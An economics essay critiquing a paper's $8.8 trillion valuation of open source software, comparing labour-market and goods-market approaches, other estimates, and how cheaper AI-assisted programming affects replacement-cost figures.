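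Something like this happened with Mosaic, an early web browser. Programmers at the University of Illinois wrote it in the early 1990s, along with the free server software that became Apache. According to Greenstein and Nagle's *Digital Dark Matter and the Economic Contribution of Apache* (2013), the university licensed Mosaic to a company that licensed it to more than a hundred others, including Microsoft. Netscape did write its own browser from scratch, but its business was selling software.

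Irina Telyukova, a former economics professor, made Whitacre's point independently on a podcast (Aker and Mull, *The Value of Software with Irina Telyukova*). Without open source, she said, "somebody would write the software and sell it". She still thought the paper was a good baseline.

In an appendix, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou describe a goods-market approach, in which one firm recreates a package and charges the others for it. According to Whitacre, this approach gives a value of $177 million, about one fifty-thousandth of $8.8 trillion. They say they put more weight on the labour-market approach because of the "complexities and assumptions one has to make due to lack of data" for the goods-market approach.

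Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou are right that data is a problem for the goods-market approach. Estimating what vendors would charge requires knowing how many firms would buy each package at each price and how many vendors would compete, and nobody has this information for thousands of packages that have never had a price. But the labour-market approach avoids the problem only by assuming that nobody would sell software, which is a bigger assumption than most of those it replaces. Whitacre emailed the authors to suggest that they either defend this choice properly or make the goods-market approach their main method.

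He reported at the time that Nagle had not responded on social media, and none of the three authors seems to have answered the objection publicly since. Nagle discussed the difficulty of valuing open source with SiliconANGLE in June 2025 and with GW OSPO that December, but neither article mentions that users might buy from vendors instead. Linux Foundation researchers have come close to Whitacre's view. In a February 2026 report that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, they advise users to value open source against the next-best alternative, which could be buying a product or developing one.

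Economists who assess publicly funded research centres have a rule for choosing between the two methods. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) values free software at the price of a commercial equivalent if there is one, and counts the full development cost for every user only if no equivalent exists or will exist. *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider* (2016) applies the rule to software from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It values ROOT, a data analysis program, at the price of a commercial licence, which ranges from nothing to €17,000 a year. For GEANT4, which simulates how particles pass through matter, it counts the development cost of about €35 million once for each research centre that uses the program but did not contribute to it.

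So the labour-market approach has a precedent, but that precedent involves specialised software with few potential buyers. A package that thousands of companies use would be much more attractive to a vendor.

### Is it worth only $177 million, then?

Whitacre added the $177 million to the $3.4 trillion that companies spent on software in 2020 and concluded that without open source they would spend 1.00005 times as much. This can't be quite right. Writing the packages even once would cost $4.15 billion, so vendors who earned only $177 million would lose almost $4 billion and would have no reason to write them. The $177 million may be a yearly amount, or it may be based on very low assumed prices. The passages that Whitacre quotes don't show how it was calculated.

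If vendors recovered only the $4.15 billion, companies' spending would rise by about 0.12 percent for one year. That increase is still tiny, so Whitacre's objection to the claim that spending would be 3.5 times higher holds even after the correction.

But he is wrong to treat the extra spending as the value of open source. In the forum post he says that if companies bought replacements, open source would be "worth $200 million". A buyer may gain far more from software than it pays. If a vendor charged so much that half of curl's users gave it up, those users would spend nothing on it and still be worse off.

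### What would firms lose?

A commenter in the Hacker News thread on the Heise article also objected that many firms use only part of a package, and that many would stop using it if they had to pay even 1 or 10 percent of what it would cost to write. The commenter said these firms might do the job by hand or decide it wasn't worth doing.

Replacing only the part of a package that a firm uses can cost much less than replacing all of it. A firm that needed only 1,000 lines of a 10,000-line package could write them for about $20,000, instead of spending $253,000 on the whole package.

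To see the effect of falling demand, suppose a package costs $1 million to write and 1,000 firms use all of it. It is worth $2 million to each of 100 firms, and $20,000 to each of the other 900. The total benefit is therefore $218 million. The loss if the free package disappeared would depend on what the firms could do instead:

| Without the free package | Loss to the 1,000 firms | Loss to society, including any vendor |
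|---|---|---|
| Every firm rewrites it (the paper's method) | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Firms rewrite it only if that pays | $118 million | $118 million |
| One vendor without competitors charges just under $1 million | about $118 million | $19 million |
| Competition forces a vendor to sell at cost | $1 million | $1 million |

In the second case, 100 firms spend $1 million each, and the other 900 go without and lose $18 million in total. In the third, the same 100 firms pay the vendor almost as much as they would have spent on programmers, but the vendor keeps most of it as profit. Society loses only the $1 million it takes to write the package and the $18 million in benefits to the firms that can't afford it. In the last case, each firm pays $1,000 and continues as before.

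The paper's method values the package at more than four times its total benefit to firms, because it assumes that 900 of them would each spend $1 million to keep something worth $20,000 to each. The method would be right only if the package were worth at least $1 million to every firm and nobody could sell a replacement.

The real distribution of benefits is unknown, so the example can't show how far the $8.8 trillion is from the true loss. It does show why the error from these assumptions is in one direction. A firm that can write a package for $1 million will not pay a vendor more than that, and will not write it at all for a smaller benefit. (On the podcast, Telyukova suggested that a buyer would pay "at least" the cost of development, but that cost is the most it would pay.)

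There are exceptions. A start-up that couldn't raise $1 million would lose the whole $2 million benefit, and other firms would lose money while they waited for their programmers to finish.

### Benefits that the total leaves out

Villa thinks the $8.8 trillion estimate is "almost certainly too small". He says web browsers seem to be missing from it, in addition to operating systems. By his account, browsers are second in complexity only to the core of an operating system, and nearly everyone uses one.

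Adding operating systems alone could more than double the total. If 10,000 firms used one that cost as much to write as Debian (one to two billion dollars), the paper's method would add $10 trillion to $20 trillion. But 10,000 firms would never each write an operating system, which is a good argument against the method. Villa is right that the authors left out very valuable software, but multiplying the cost of writing it by the number of users would not measure its value.

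Cowen thinks the figure is too low for a different reason. In the column that TechCentral reprinted, he argues that commercial vendors must "compete against free", which keeps their prices down. Even people who never use open source can benefit. If prices would otherwise be 10 percent higher, buyers of $3.4 trillion worth of software would save about $340 billion a year. Most of that would be a transfer from vendors to customers, but lower prices also let more people buy the software, which is a gain for society.

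The paper's demand-side estimate also covers only use by firms. It excludes the value to a student who learns to program with free tools or a household that watches films with VLC.

### Value created and the price a maintainer could charge

In *Putting a Price Tag on Open Source*, Gaynor distinguishes the value a package creates from what its maintainer could charge for it. He argues that people often confuse the two and forget about competition. Anyone may copy an open source project and develop it separately, which programmers call forking. When the owner of the database Redis tried to earn more from it, other developers forked it to create Valkey, a free competitor.

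The package in the example benefits its users by $218 million, but its maintainer might not be able to charge for it, because somebody else could offer the same code for free. Nearly all the benefit would then be consumer surplus, the benefit users get beyond what they pay. A maintainer's low income is therefore poor evidence that a package has little value.

A project's income can even fall while its use grows. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Tailwind CSS, a package for styling web pages. Its downloads have risen steadily, but its creator reports that revenue is down by almost 80 percent. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI tools now choose and use packages for programmers, who therefore have less contact with the packages' maintainers.

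Gaynor also argues that some of the value exists only because the price is zero. Even a one-cent price would require a payment system, a definition of what counts as a copy and, for many customers, approval of a new supplier. This is a serious problem for Whitacre's alternative. If buying the package in the example took $1,000 worth of paperwork per firm, the loss in the cheapest case would double to $2 million. An application with the average 526 open source components could require hundreds of such purchases. Vendors would probably bundle packages to reduce the paperwork, but some small packages might have no seller.

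Free software can be better than its users need. Gaynor quotes the programmer Avery Pennarun, who says that it sometimes reaches a quality no market would rationally pay for. Firms that had to pay for a replacement might settle for something worse, in which case the cost of recreating the original would overstate their loss.

### Other estimates of open source's value

Nagle had used the price of a commercial alternative a decade earlier. In 2011, he and Greenstein scanned about 1 percent of US internet addresses and estimated that 4.3 million public web servers were running Apache. Replacing Apache with Microsoft's competing product would cost $2 billion at $469 a copy, or more than $12 billion at $2,999. Greenstein and Nagle warn that these figures don't measure what users gain from Apache, since many would value it above the market price, and that Microsoft might charge more if Apache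 weren't free. Their study shows that researchers can estimate the cost of buying replacements, at least for a program with a close commercial competitor and users who can be counted.

In *A First Look at Open-Source Software Investment in the United States*, Robbins, Korkmaz and colleagues (2021) estimated that the open source code US contributors added on GitHub in 2019 cost $38 billion to produce, including overheads. They valued the accumulated stock at nearly $120 billion in 2012 dollars, after depreciation of 30 percent a year. This is almost 30 times Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou's supply-side value of $4.15 billion, even though it covers only the US. The main reason is presumably that Robbins and colleagues began with 5.2 million repositories, whether or not any firm used them, while Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou counted only widely used packages.

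Their formula is also odd because it multiplies wages by the months a project lasts instead of the person-months of work. This understates the cost of large projects and overstates the cost of very small ones. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* attributes the $38 billion to companies, but Robbins and colleagues also included universities, government agencies and independent developers.

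The European Commission study's GDP estimate, €65 to €95 billion a year, is closer to what policymakers usually mean by economic value, but the cause of the extra output is hard to establish. A country with a strong technology industry may both write more open source software and grow faster for other reasons. GDP also misses most of the benefit people get from free products.

According to Wladawsky-Berger, organisations in a late 2025 Linux Foundation survey with 567 usable responses reported that the benefits of using open source were 4.8 times the costs. This figure at least concerns benefits, but a ratio doesn't give their total value. The respondents may also be unusually enthusiastic, since 72 percent of their organisations contribute to open source.

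Economists can estimate consumer surplus by asking people how much money they would accept to give something up. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford working paper, applied this method to Americans' use of AI chatbots. In March 2026, respondents wanted an average of $124.50 to give up chatbots for one month, but the median was only $11.40. The benefits of open source packages could be just as uneven, with a few firms receiving most of them. The survey method would be harder to use for packages, though, because many firms don't know which ones they depend on.

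### What happens when programming gets cheaper?

A replacement-cost estimate falls when programming gets cheaper, even if the software is just as useful. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, report that the lowest cost for an AI system to solve 60 percent of a set of coding exercises fell from $186.50 to $4.80 in eight months, a factor of 39. The same fall in the cost of rewriting packages would reduce $8.8 trillion to about $226 billion. Finished software has not become cheaper that quickly, since someone still has to check and maintain it. But lines of code are already a worse guide to effort. Malo and colleagues describe the Craft suite, a set of applications that developers and AI agents expanded to 2.6 million lines in 12 days. With the 2024 paper's settings, COCOMO II would estimate the work at more than 13,000 person-months, or about $90 million, although the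 developers rate the typical application as only half ready. *ACEM* (2026), a proposed cost model for AI agents, points out that the formula's adjustments are for human factors such as programmers' experience.

Cheaper programming also makes it more realistic to assume that firms would build replacements themselves. In a 2026 McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build it with coding agents. If the package in the example cost $10,000 to write instead of $1 million, all 1,000 firms would find it worth rewriting. The paper's method would then give $10 million, which is what the firms would lose if no vendor appeared. Their benefit from the package would still be $218 million. However, this assumes that programming would be just as cheap without open source. Koren and colleagues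 explain that AI agents often assemble open source packages, so without those packages the agents would have much more code to write.
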